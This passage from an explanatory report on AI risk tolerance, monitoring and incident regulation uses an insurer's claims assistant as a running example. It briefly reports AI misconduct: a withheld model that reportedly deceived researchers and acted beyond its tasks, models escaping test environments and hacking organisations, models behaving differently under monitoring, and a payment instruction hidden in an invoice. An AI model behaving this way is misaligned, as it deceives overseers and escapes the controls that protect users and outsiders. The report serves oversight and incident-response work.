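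Safety margins also need to allow for progress between reviews. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would more than triple in six months. If a developer reviews its safeguards twice a year and needs stronger ones before its models can complete 40-hour tasks, it should strengthen them when the models can complete tasks of about 13 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety margins, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave them out.

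### What developers' frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI released that December, scored the 12 frameworks that had appeared. It rated each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

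Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

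A company with weak governance could copy much of what it needs from its competitors, but less on evaluating risks, the area that includes risk tolerance. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came closest on severity, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but it did not say what probability it would accept. A $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $100 million a year at a yearly probability of 1 in 10, and $100,000 a year at 1 in 10,000.

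Stelling and colleagues also gave lower scores for phrases such as "may consider", because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept such a promise. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Unless regulators also set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, the fines give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

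The scores have important limits. A company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation, although it had promised to share its test results. The researchers mostly checked whether a framework included a practice, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers assessed.

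The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which company is safest. The finding that no company stated an acceptable probability is much stronger, because anyone can check it by reading the 12 documents.

### Three kinds of unsolved problem

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems in managing the risks of advanced AI into three classes, by the reason they remain unsolved. The table gives two examples of each class.

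| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Experts lack a scientific or technical consensus | How to build comprehensive risk models with little historical data. How to judge the effectiveness of safeguards that have no track record |
| AI practice conflicts with established risk management | How to tie limits on acceptable risk to actual harm. How to combine very different risks into one decision |
| Organisations apply agreed practices poorly | How to get developers to apply their limits consistently, so that outsiders can compare them. How to oversee a developer's use of new models inside its own company |

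The classes call for different responses. More research might show how often a new safeguard fails, but a developer can decide who must approve the internal use of a new model without waiting for research. That decision matters because developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them.

Combining different risks is difficult even for the insurer. Its assistant might have a small chance of leaking medical records and also give slightly worse answers to customers who write in a second language. To add these risks together, the insurer would have to decide how much unfair treatment is equivalent to a leak. It could instead set a separate limit for each risk and reject the assistant if it exceeded either. That is simpler, but an assistant just inside 20 such limits might still be too risky overall.

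The survey deliberately offers no solutions, and Ziosi and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. It is mainly useful for showing which failures developers could correct now.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

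The decision shows that a developer can act on an internal standard even when it has a strong incentive to release a model. Observers had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI withheld the model after finding behaviour that it considered unacceptable, which is how a threshold should work. It did not need to estimate the probability of a disaster first.

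It is harder to judge whether the standard was strict enough. Outsiders find out when a company publicly rejects a model, but not when a model only just passes. Without a published pass mark, they also cannot tell whether the next model has to meet the same standard. OpenAI's decision could give some reassurance to an insurer choosing a model, but it would not show how much risk OpenAI accepts in the models it releases.

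### Who should set the limit

NIST leaves risk tolerance to organisations and to the rules of their sectors. A company knows its product and can adjust its limits quickly, but, as the ACLU objected in 2022, other people may bear the harm. If the insurer considered only its own finances, it might tolerate any number of wrongful denials that went undiscovered. Competition can also push companies to accept more risk, although *The Singapore Consensus* suggests that even rivals might find it in their interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds.

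The American aviation regulator sets the limit on failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. They must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Ziosi and colleagues explain that British nuclear regulation uses two limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an established principle is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

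An AI regulator could copy this approach, but could not easily enforce it with current estimates. The highest probability in the insurer's range is 100 times the lowest, the same ratio as between the two nuclear limits, so the regulator might be unable to tell whether a system was unacceptable or perfectly fine. For now, it could more easily enforce limits on things it can count, such as wrongful denials in an independent sample, or require staff to approve certain decisions.

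Some researchers want members of the public to help set limits, for instance through panels. The insurer could ask a panel of policyholders to choose between instant answers with ten wrongful denials a month and next-day answers with two. The panel could not estimate the error rates, but its members are better placed than the insurer to say whether the extra speed is worth eight more wrongful denials a month. A regulator could use such judgements to set an industry-wide maximum and let each insurer choose a stricter limit.

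## Since 2025: monitoring systems in use and reporting incidents

A limit on wrongful denials protects customers only if somebody notices when the assistant exceeds it. Tests before launch cannot show whether the assistant will stay within the limit, because the model, the software around it and the customers' questions may all change later. The insurer therefore needs post-deployment monitoring, meaning any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in use. In 2025 NIST asked practitioners what makes such monitoring difficult.

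### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for 33 federal employees, 26 invited specialists from outside government, and 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring. The table applies these six kinds to the insurer.

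| Kind of monitoring | What the insurer would ask | A difficulty from the workshops or papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the answers about cover still right? | The correct answers arrive late, cost too much or do not exist |
| Operational | Is the assistant available, and does it reply quickly? | Different machines hold different parts of the log |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers, and what do they do next? | Most customers ignore surveys, and those who reply tend to be unhappy |
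| Security | Is anybody tricking the assistant into revealing claim records? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the assistant follow insurance and privacy law? | The rules differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers give up valid claims more often than others? | Few agreed measures exist, and the harm may be too thinly spread to see in any one case |

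Five obstacles affect every kind of monitoring. Practitioners lack methods and tools they can trust, and are often unsure what to measure. They cannot see enough of how their systems work or what other companies have learned. Products change faster than people can check them. Competition and paperwork discourage monitoring, and companies have little incentive to report what they find. Monitoring also takes money, computing power and expert staff.

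Rao and colleagues separate gaps, barriers and open questions. A gap is a subject that has received too little attention, such as how people change their behaviour after months of using an AI system. A barrier is a known obstacle, such as the cost of having experts supply correct answers. An open question is one that practitioners have not settled, such as how often to check a system. In principle, a gap needs research, a barrier needs money or access, and an open question needs a decision, but the categories overlap. Rao and colleagues class the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier, while NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the same work, lists methods for detecting it as a gap.

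The study is good evidence that practitioners face these problems, because people who disagree about solutions described similar difficulties. But it cannot show how common or severe the problems are. NIST invited the specialists for their knowledge of monitoring, so they were not a random sample of organisations that use AI. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose more than one role. One participant could supply ten comments. The researchers also found many of the papers by following citations from papers they had already chosen.

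The same caution applies to comparisons between topics. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and the researchers suggest this could mean the subject is underexplored. That is plausible, but the difference could also reflect who attended the workshop. To find out how many insurers keep usable logs, a regulator would have to ask a random sample of insurers and inspect some of their logs.

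### From a log to a decision

Monitoring starts with logging. For each answer, the insurer's vendor should record the customer's question, the policy clauses the software retrieved, the answer, the time, and the versions of the model and instructions. Without a record of the clauses, a claims handler who finds a wrong answer cannot tell whether the search or the model caused it.

The insurer then chooses which answers people will read. It can use both a random sample and a sample of denials of cover if it keeps the results separate, because the denials would exaggerate the overall error rate.

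Software can also screen every answer and flag the suspicious ones for people to review. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, meaning that it could cost a customer money or a valid claim. The screen catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers a month:

harmful answers flagged = 100 × 95% = 95

harmless answers flagged = 99,900 × 2% = 1,998

total flags = 95 + 1,998 = 2,093

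Only 4.5% of the flags are correct, though a manager who heard that the screen was "95% accurate" might expect most of them to be. As with the hospital alerts, false alarms outnumber correct flags because the condition is rare.

The screen is still well worth having. At six minutes an answer, handlers would need 209 hours to review the flagged answers, or about 2.2 hours for each harmful answer they found. If they read answers at random, they would need 100 hours to find each harmful one.

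The insurer can reduce the work by making the screen less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. Handlers would need 58 hours to review about 580 flags, but the screen would miss 20 harmful answers instead of five. Catching the other 15 with the more sensitive setting takes an extra 151 hours, or about ten hours and $500 per answer. That is worth spending if the answer would have cost a customer a $20,000 claim, but not if it named the wrong form.

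Reviewers make mistakes too. They see 21 false alarms for every real one, so they may start to dismiss flags without reading them properly. If they miss a fifth of the flagged answers that are harmful, the whole process catches 76 out of 100 harmful answers instead of 95.

The insurer also has to check the screen's 95% detection rate, which is hard to do from ordinary traffic. Only five of the roughly 97,900 unflagged answers are harmful, so a random sample of 500 of them would almost certainly contain none. It would probably contain none even if the screen missed half of all harmful answers. A better method is to plant 200 answers that experts know to be harmful and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 190, the true rate is probably between about 91% and 97%, provided that the planted answers resemble the real ones. They may not, because experts tend to plant mistakes they already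 know about. If the screen is itself a language model, it may also miss the mistakes that it would have made.

### Thresholds and responses

Next the insurer decides which results should trigger action. The number of flags is a poor guide, although the software counts them automatically. If harmful answers doubled from 100 to 200 a month, flags would rise only from 2,093 to 2,186. Even without any increase in harmful answers, the count would vary by chance between about 2,004 and 2,182 in 19 months out of 20, so the doubling would barely show.

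The number of harmful answers that handlers have confirmed is much more informative. It would double from 95 to 190, far outside the usual range of about 76 to 114. The insurer could even check weekly, because an ordinary week would have about 22 confirmed cases and rarely more than 31, while each week after the doubling would have about 44. But if handlers were two weeks behind with their reviews, the warning would also come two weeks late.

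A warning is useful only if somebody knows how to respond to it. One workshop participant told NIST it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In a talk, Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to prepare one decision tree for containing an AI system. It should cover what they can isolate without stopping the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. In the talk's abstract, published by NIST (2026), he warns that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans.

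The insurer's decision tree could be short. If handlers confirm more than 31 harmful answers in a week, the vendor sends every denial of cover to staff and restores the previous instructions. If the next 1,000 answers are no better, the vendor switches to its reserve model. Someone then searches the log for customers who received bad answers. The insurer can test the plan on a quiet afternoon, which would probably reveal practical problems such as a lost password.

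### Privacy, cost and commercial secrecy

A log detailed enough to explain a wrong answer may contain a customer's medical history. The insurer can remove names, but it cannot always remove the illness, because a claims handler may need to know it to judge whether a travel policy covers the claim. Rao and colleagues describe this as a conflict between privacy and detail. Some tools reduce the problem by reporting only patterns. Anthropic's Clio, for example, summarises what people use the company's models for. The insurer could learn from such a tool that questions about floods had doubled, but not which ten customers had wrongly given up their claims.

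The insurer could let handlers who already have access to claims read complete records, give the vendor only the records it needs to repair a fault, and delete the rest after a fixed period. If that period is too short, the log might be gone before a customer discovers a wrongful denial, perhaps a year later when a neighbour's insurer pays for the same damage.

Reviewing the 2,093 flags would cost about $10,500 a month at $50 an hour, which creates a conflict between the parties. The vendor has little reason to pay for this unless its customers ask, and the insurer may not ask if it never hears about most of the harm. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers of agents may have to pay a "monitorability tax", accepting slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep their systems easy to monitor.

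Commercial secrecy makes it harder to diagnose faults and warn others about them. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. If the vendor's contracts promise to keep each insurer's data private, it may also be unable to show a second insurer the conversations that exposed a fault at the first. Each insurer could agree to let the vendor share a description of any fault, with an invented example in place of the customer's words.

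### Agents that work across several firms

Monitoring gets harder when an AI agent deals with agents at other companies. Suppose an insurer's agent orders a repair through a building company's agent, and a bank's agent pays the builder twice. The insurer's log shows one order, the builder's shows two invoices, and the bank's shows two payments that matched their invoices. Each log may be accurate, but nobody can see the cause without combining them. If the companies' clocks differ by a minute, investigators may still be unable to tell which message came first.

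Besides the problem with clocks, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant, according to work by Biswas that Rao and colleagues cite. The companies could attach a shared reference number to every message about the repair, so that investigators could at least match the records. Investigators would also need to know which agent sent each message, and on whose authority. South and colleagues have proposed providing agents with credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program permission to use another service.

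Identifiers for agents are not yet standard, and users can easily remove the hidden marks that some developers put in AI-generated text. Identifiers also bring back the privacy problem, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who its user is. For now, the insurer's best protection may be to limit what the agent can do alone. If staff must approve any payment above $500, the insurer relies less on other companies' logs to prevent a large loss.

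### A proposal for continual risk estimation

Counting confirmed errors shows that something has gone wrong, but not why. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, published in November, propose software that would estimate the causes of risk continuously and adjust the system to keep the risk within set limits. They divide a system's risk approximately into three parts:

total risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from the model

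Each part has a budget, which is the most risk the organisation will accept from that source. CENTRY receives only the inputs and outputs of the system it monitors and a record of its own past interventions. Before and during use, its operators can train it on a database of earlier cases. Each case contains an interaction, the state of risk behind it, the monitored system's configuration at the time, and the evidence linking the behaviour to its cause, such as an audit or a controlled experiment.

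CENTRY works in a repeating cycle. It predicts the next interaction by assigning probabilities to what might happen, then measures how surprising the actual one was:

surprise = −ln(probability that CENTRY gave to what happened)

An interaction with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. CENTRY then updates four estimates to explain the surprise, each with its own uncertainty. The estimate for the current interaction can change quickly, while those for the risks from data, hardware and the model change slowly. After a storm, a sudden run of flood questions should mostly affect the fast estimate. If odd answers continued for weeks, the slow estimates should change. CENTRY then updates its predictions and chooses an intervention, such as restricting a data source or replacing the model, by weighing the expected risk against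 the downsides of intervening.

It is sensible to keep a measure of uncertainty and to separate brief disturbances from lasting ones, but surprise is a weak signal of harm. If the assistant has always misread the flood exclusion, its next wrongful denial will not be surprising. CENTRY could link such denials to risk only if its database contained similar cases, which somebody would first have to find and explain.

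It may also be impossible to identify the cause from behaviour alone, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. The same wrong answer about a burst pipe could come from an outdated policy document or from a model that misread the current one. They call their division into three sources a deliberately restricted first approximation. It leaves out human oversight and the setting in which people use the system, although an operator could add them. At the insurer, those may matter more than the hardware.

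Most of the support for CENTRY is mathematical. One theorem concerns the chance that the true risk exceeds its budget. This can happen in two ways: CENTRY's rating is also too high, or the rating looks acceptable and is wrong. If the first has a probability of at most 2% and the second at most 1%, then

chance that true risk exceeds its budget ≤ 2% + 1% = 3%

The reasoning is correct, but the insurer would have to know that CENTRY misses real danger 1% of the time, and measuring that rate requires the ground truth that monitoring usually lacks. Other results assume that conditions change slowly. Banerjee and Raju warn that one of these guarantees weakens when conditions change abruptly, as they might if a developer replaced a model overnight.

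The paper also works through an illustrative example, but it does not list a trial on a system in use among its contributions. CENTRY is therefore a research proposal, and the insurer has no reason to buy it yet. In a convincing trial, researchers would run it beside an ordinary screen for several months, introduce faults with known causes, and compare how quickly each method found them.

Banerjee and Raju describe a more modest method, by Zhang and colleagues, that combines many automated judgements with a few human ones. In a simplified version, suppose the software marks 8% of all 100,000 answers as wrong. In a random sample of 500, it marks 7.6% as wrong but handlers mark 4.8%, so the software's figure is 2.8 points too high. Subtracting this from 8% gives an estimate of 5.2% for all the answers. This estimate is more precise than one from the sample alone if the software usually agrees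 with the handlers. The insurer can calculate it from records it already has.

### Incident databases

An insurer with a new assistant has few failures of its own to study, so it might consult one of several public databases of AI incidents, such as the OECD's or the independent AI Incident Database. Each uses its own criteria, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage.

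Suppose that in one year insurers' assistants wrongly deny 1,000 claims and insult ten customers. Journalists report only one of the denials, because most customers never discover the mistake, but five of the insults, because readers find the screenshots funny. An insurer that ranked its risks by the number of entries in the database would then put insults first, even though wrongful denials were 100 times as common.

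Trends can mislead in the same way. If newspapers assign twice as many reporters to AI, the number of entries may double even though nothing has changed for customers. An incident database also can't show a failure rate unless somebody counts how often people used the systems without trouble. The entries are more useful as examples of what can happen. The insurer could read 50 of them in a day and consider whether its own assistant could fail in the same ways.

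In the Carnegie Mellon University presentation *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests learning from aviation, where reports cover the whole journey and staff can report problems anonymously. Turri proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that officials can investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. These proposals would correct much of the bias towards newsworthy events, but they partly conflict, because investigators cannot easily question an anonymous witness. A trusted office could learn the witness's identity, verify the report, and remove the name before sharing the report.

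Turri also suggests linking incidents to public registers of AI systems, which would help investigators trace a system's history. If the registers recorded how much people used each system, researchers could begin to calculate failure rates. These rates would still omit failures that the people affected never discover, such as when a customer never learns that her rejected claim was valid.

### NIST's workshop of May 2026

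Turri was speaking at a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, held on 14 May 2026. In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. It would be an attack if a thief tricked the insurer's assistant in order to copy claim records, and a malfunction if the assistant invented a deadline. Security teams have long experience of attacks on software, but a malfunction may involve no intruder and no broken rule, so their usual alerts may not trigger.

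NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. The main areas for further work include updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, and helping developers prepare. NIST also wants better evidence collection, more information sharing about incidents, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

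These findings repeat several complaints from the 2025 workshops, which makes it more likely that the problems are widespread. However, they are again the views of people who chose to attend, and NIST has so far set out an agenda but no method. The insurer may also wait a long time for help, because Raunak and Cihon's plan for misuse and malfunction emphasizes national security and public safety, and ten wrongly abandoned claims a month are unlikely to fall under either.

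*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from routine sharing of safety information and from containing an incident. The forum warns against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against rules under which sharing a warning accidentally creates a duty to report. Its members would benefit from lighter duties, but the second warning is reasonable, because a developer might stop making informal calls to competitors if it expected every call to start an official process. An authority could address the first concern by asking for a brief notice within days and a full analysis later.

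### The October 2026 practices

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. The width of that range is evidence of poor monitoring, since a company with good records could count the escapes.

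In October three US agencies responded with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In general terms, the agencies recommend the following:

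- Before an incident, give agents only the access they need, prepare ways to stop them, hold drills and work with independent auditors.
- During testing, watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work.
- When something goes wrong, preserve the evidence and shut the activity down.
- Before restarting, verify and strengthen the controls that failed.
- Afterwards, coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

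A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become one. Suppose the insurer lets an agent prepare payments but not send them. If the agent finds a way to send $30,000 on its own initiative, that is a control incident. If the bank happens to block the payment, the event may count as a near-miss. If a fraudster hides an instruction to pay in an uploaded invoice and the agent follows it, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would primarily be an attack. A wrongful denial of cover would usually be none of these, because the assistant is supposed to answer such questions and answered one badly.

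Recording near-misses is a good idea because they are likely to happen more often than incidents and to provide lessons with less harm. But the agencies leave a common severity scale for future work. Until they produce one, two companies could grade the same event differently, and nobody could reliably compare their records.

The advice to check the monitors addresses a real weakness. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because people could not read so much data. If a company's agents took ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, checking the 10,000 false alarms at two minutes each would occupy about 42 full-time staff. The agencies accept AI monitors but caution against relying on them alone. Cybersecurity experts whom Johnson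 consulted favoured combining them with human oversight and technical limits. For example, blocking an agent's internet access protects outsiders even if every monitor misses its attempt to connect.

The agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. This could prevent a team under pressure from approving its own restart, although executives face commercial pressure too. Independent auditors could check both groups, but critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too much on a few small organisations such as METR. They ask why the companies do not use established incident response firms. Those firms know how to trace an intrusion, while METR knows more about how models behave, so a serious investigation would probably need both kinds of expertise.

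NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use such systems, not only those that train or test them, to adopt the practices. The insurer could sensibly start by restricting its agent's access, rehearsing a shutdown and keeping the evidence, all of which cost little. It has less reason to copy controls designed for an agent that can break into other companies' networks, unless it plans to give its own agent similar tools.

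## 2026: regulators revise their guidance, and what is known about its use

Three US agencies recommended voluntary practices in October 2026, and US bank regulators also loosened their guidance that year. In April, the bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models with a text that leaves out generative AI. In November, one of them, the OCC, gave its examiners a separate document, mainly on generative AI and agents.

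### The end of SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued revised guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. It completely replaced SR 11-7. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew three related documents: a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring, and a booklet in the OCC's handbook.

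The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new approach as risk-based. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also suit smaller banks with many complex models. It still covers validating vendors' products, but the Federal Reserve and OCC state that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

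The OCC says the guidance excludes generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can use the guidance for a model that predicts loan defaults, but not for a generative assistant that explains a loan's terms to customers. The exclusion is understandable because a bank cannot back-test a paragraph of advice, but it left banks without specific guidance on generative AI for more than six months.

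American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. It cited a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The growth is measured from the year before ChatGPT's release, when there were probably few such cases. The figure gives banks a reason to check their insurance, but it does not measure how often generative AI harms people, because the number of lawsuits also depends on publicity and lawyers' interest.

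### Six pillars for bank examiners

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Despite its title, it covers ordinary AI. Examiners can use the framework now, though the OCC plans to update it regularly. The OCC says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework covers banks' everyday uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Its 16 components are grouped under six pillars. The last column of the table applies them to the insurer's claims assistant, although the OCC supervises banks, not insurers.

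| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can it only explain cover, or also change a claim record? |
| Risk | The consequences of an unsuitable output or action | What does a customer lose if it wrongly denies cover? |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which answers must staff approve first? |
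| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Who reads the results of the monthly sample? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and repairing failures while the service continues | Who answers customers when the assistant is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did somebody last test the screen with planted errors? |

The framework describes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The insurer would have humans in the loop if staff approved all 5,000 monthly denials of cover before customers saw them. A supervisor watching live answers on a screen would be on the loop, but if each answer reached the customer in two seconds, she could only correct mistakes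 afterwards. The requirement of practical ability is important because many arrangements that companies call human oversight would not meet it.

Examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank should include a wrong credit decision in its credit risk whether software or a loan officer made it. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risks or to set a separate tolerance for them. This spares a bank the difficulty of combining very different risks, but the bank could accept 30 small AI risks across ten departments without anyone considering them together.

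### Risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tiers on the possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely humans oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

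Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors. They include whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, where the system came from, what it has permission to do and which other systems depend on it. A bank may assess a use before launch and again after a material change.

Suppose the insurer classified three uses in this way. A program that summarises calls for staff would come lowest, because an employee can check the recording. An agent that pays claims of up to $50,000 would come highest. The insurer should place the claims assistant near the top, at least for questions about cover. The assistant takes no action, which suggests a low tier, but a wrongful denial is often irreversible because a customer who believes it may never come back.

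The listed factors do not include the probability of failure, so two assistants with the same task and permissions could be in the same tier even if one wrongly denied cover 100 times as often as the other. That is acceptable if the tier only determines how thoroughly somebody must test a system, since the tests can reveal the difference. A tier, like a capability threshold, is easy to assign on the first day but does not measure risk.

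### Model risk, monitoring, testing and vendors

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework treats some principles of model risk management as instructive for generative AI, but lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. A bank can take into account how quickly a system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same question, and whether it relies on a model that a supplier continuously updates. If a developer released a new version every month, an annual validation would examine one version in 12. The framework gives a bank good grounds for checking more often, but does not set a frequency.

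The framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The insurer's figures show why both are needed. Suppose wrongful denials rose from ten a month to 60 while nothing else changed. The assistant's accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.95%, which nobody would notice, but customers' losses would rise from $200,000 a month to $1.2 million. Asking how the insurer looks for wrongful denials would tell an examiner whether it samples them separately, which the average would not show.

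The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. This is sensible, but a vendor that tests 300 questions and one that tests 30,000 could both call their testing proportionate. The examiner has to ask what error rate the test could rule out, because 300 answers without an error rule out only rates above about 1%.

Vendor risk comes under the assurance pillar, along with testing, documentation and internal audit. That grouping makes sense because a bank that rents a model often lacks evidence about it more than rules for it. Banks may also keep an inventory that links each use of AI to its source, and may report concentrations to their managers. An examiner could compare several banks' inventories to find models they share. The framework does not require a standard form for these inventories, so the examiner might have to do much of the matching by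 hand.

Most of these suggestions are worded with "may" or "could". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document and that nothing in it is enforceable. A bank's managers would still be unwise to ignore a published list of topics that their examiner may raise, so the framework could influence how banks prepare.

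Two other changes in bank supervision affect how much those questions matter. In August the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). If a bank with $30 billion in assets ran an assistant whose mistakes cost customers $2.4 million a year, the loss would equal 0.008% of the bank's assets. An examiner looking for threats to the bank's finances could reasonably ignore it, unless the mistakes also broke a consumer protection law.

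In September, four agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the agencies want to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches" and let each bank fit its checks to its size and suppliers. Comments closed on 16 November. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. They would therefore have a strong reason to question their vendors, but this liability would not give the developer of a vendor's model any reason to answer.

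### NIST's two drafts

On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor to its 2023 framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the earlier version's four functions and 72 outcomes. NIST has added attention to generative AI and agents, clarified the roles of different organisations, and matched the functions more closely to the stages of a system's life. NIST will take comments until 8 February 2027.

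NIST drew on more than three years of user feedback and responded to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Compared with the 2023 version, the draft puts more emphasis on using risk management to obtain the benefits of AI.

The new version is compatible with the old one, so organisations that already use the framework will not have to change much. An insurer that spent months matching its policies to the 72 outcomes can keep that work. But an organisation that met the 2023 outcomes without a good way of estimating rare failures is unlikely to need one to meet the new version. The clearer roles could help with suppliers, for example if the insurer and its vendor had each assumed that the other was testing the assistant after updates.

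A second NIST draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), covers managing AI alongside an organisation's other risks. It explains how departments can record technology risks in registers and pass them up to senior managers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) includes AI among the technologies concerned. The aim is to describe every risk in financial, mission or reputational terms, so that executives can decide whether to spend money on a better firewall, a second factory or more checks on AI.

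This would help the insurer compare the assistant with its other systems, but a purely financial register could give a perverse result. The insurer keeps the money when a customer gives up a valid claim, so ten wrongful denials a month would appear as a gain of $200,000 until somebody discovered them. The insurer would have to record them as a failure of its mission to pay valid claims, and decide how much that failure matters. The draft also requires estimates of likelihood, which AI teams often don't have.

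### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union took a different approach from the United States. Punzi and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as a binding alternative to earlier voluntary principles, which had limited practical effect and left companies too much discretion. The Act bans some uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. It defines a system's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name.

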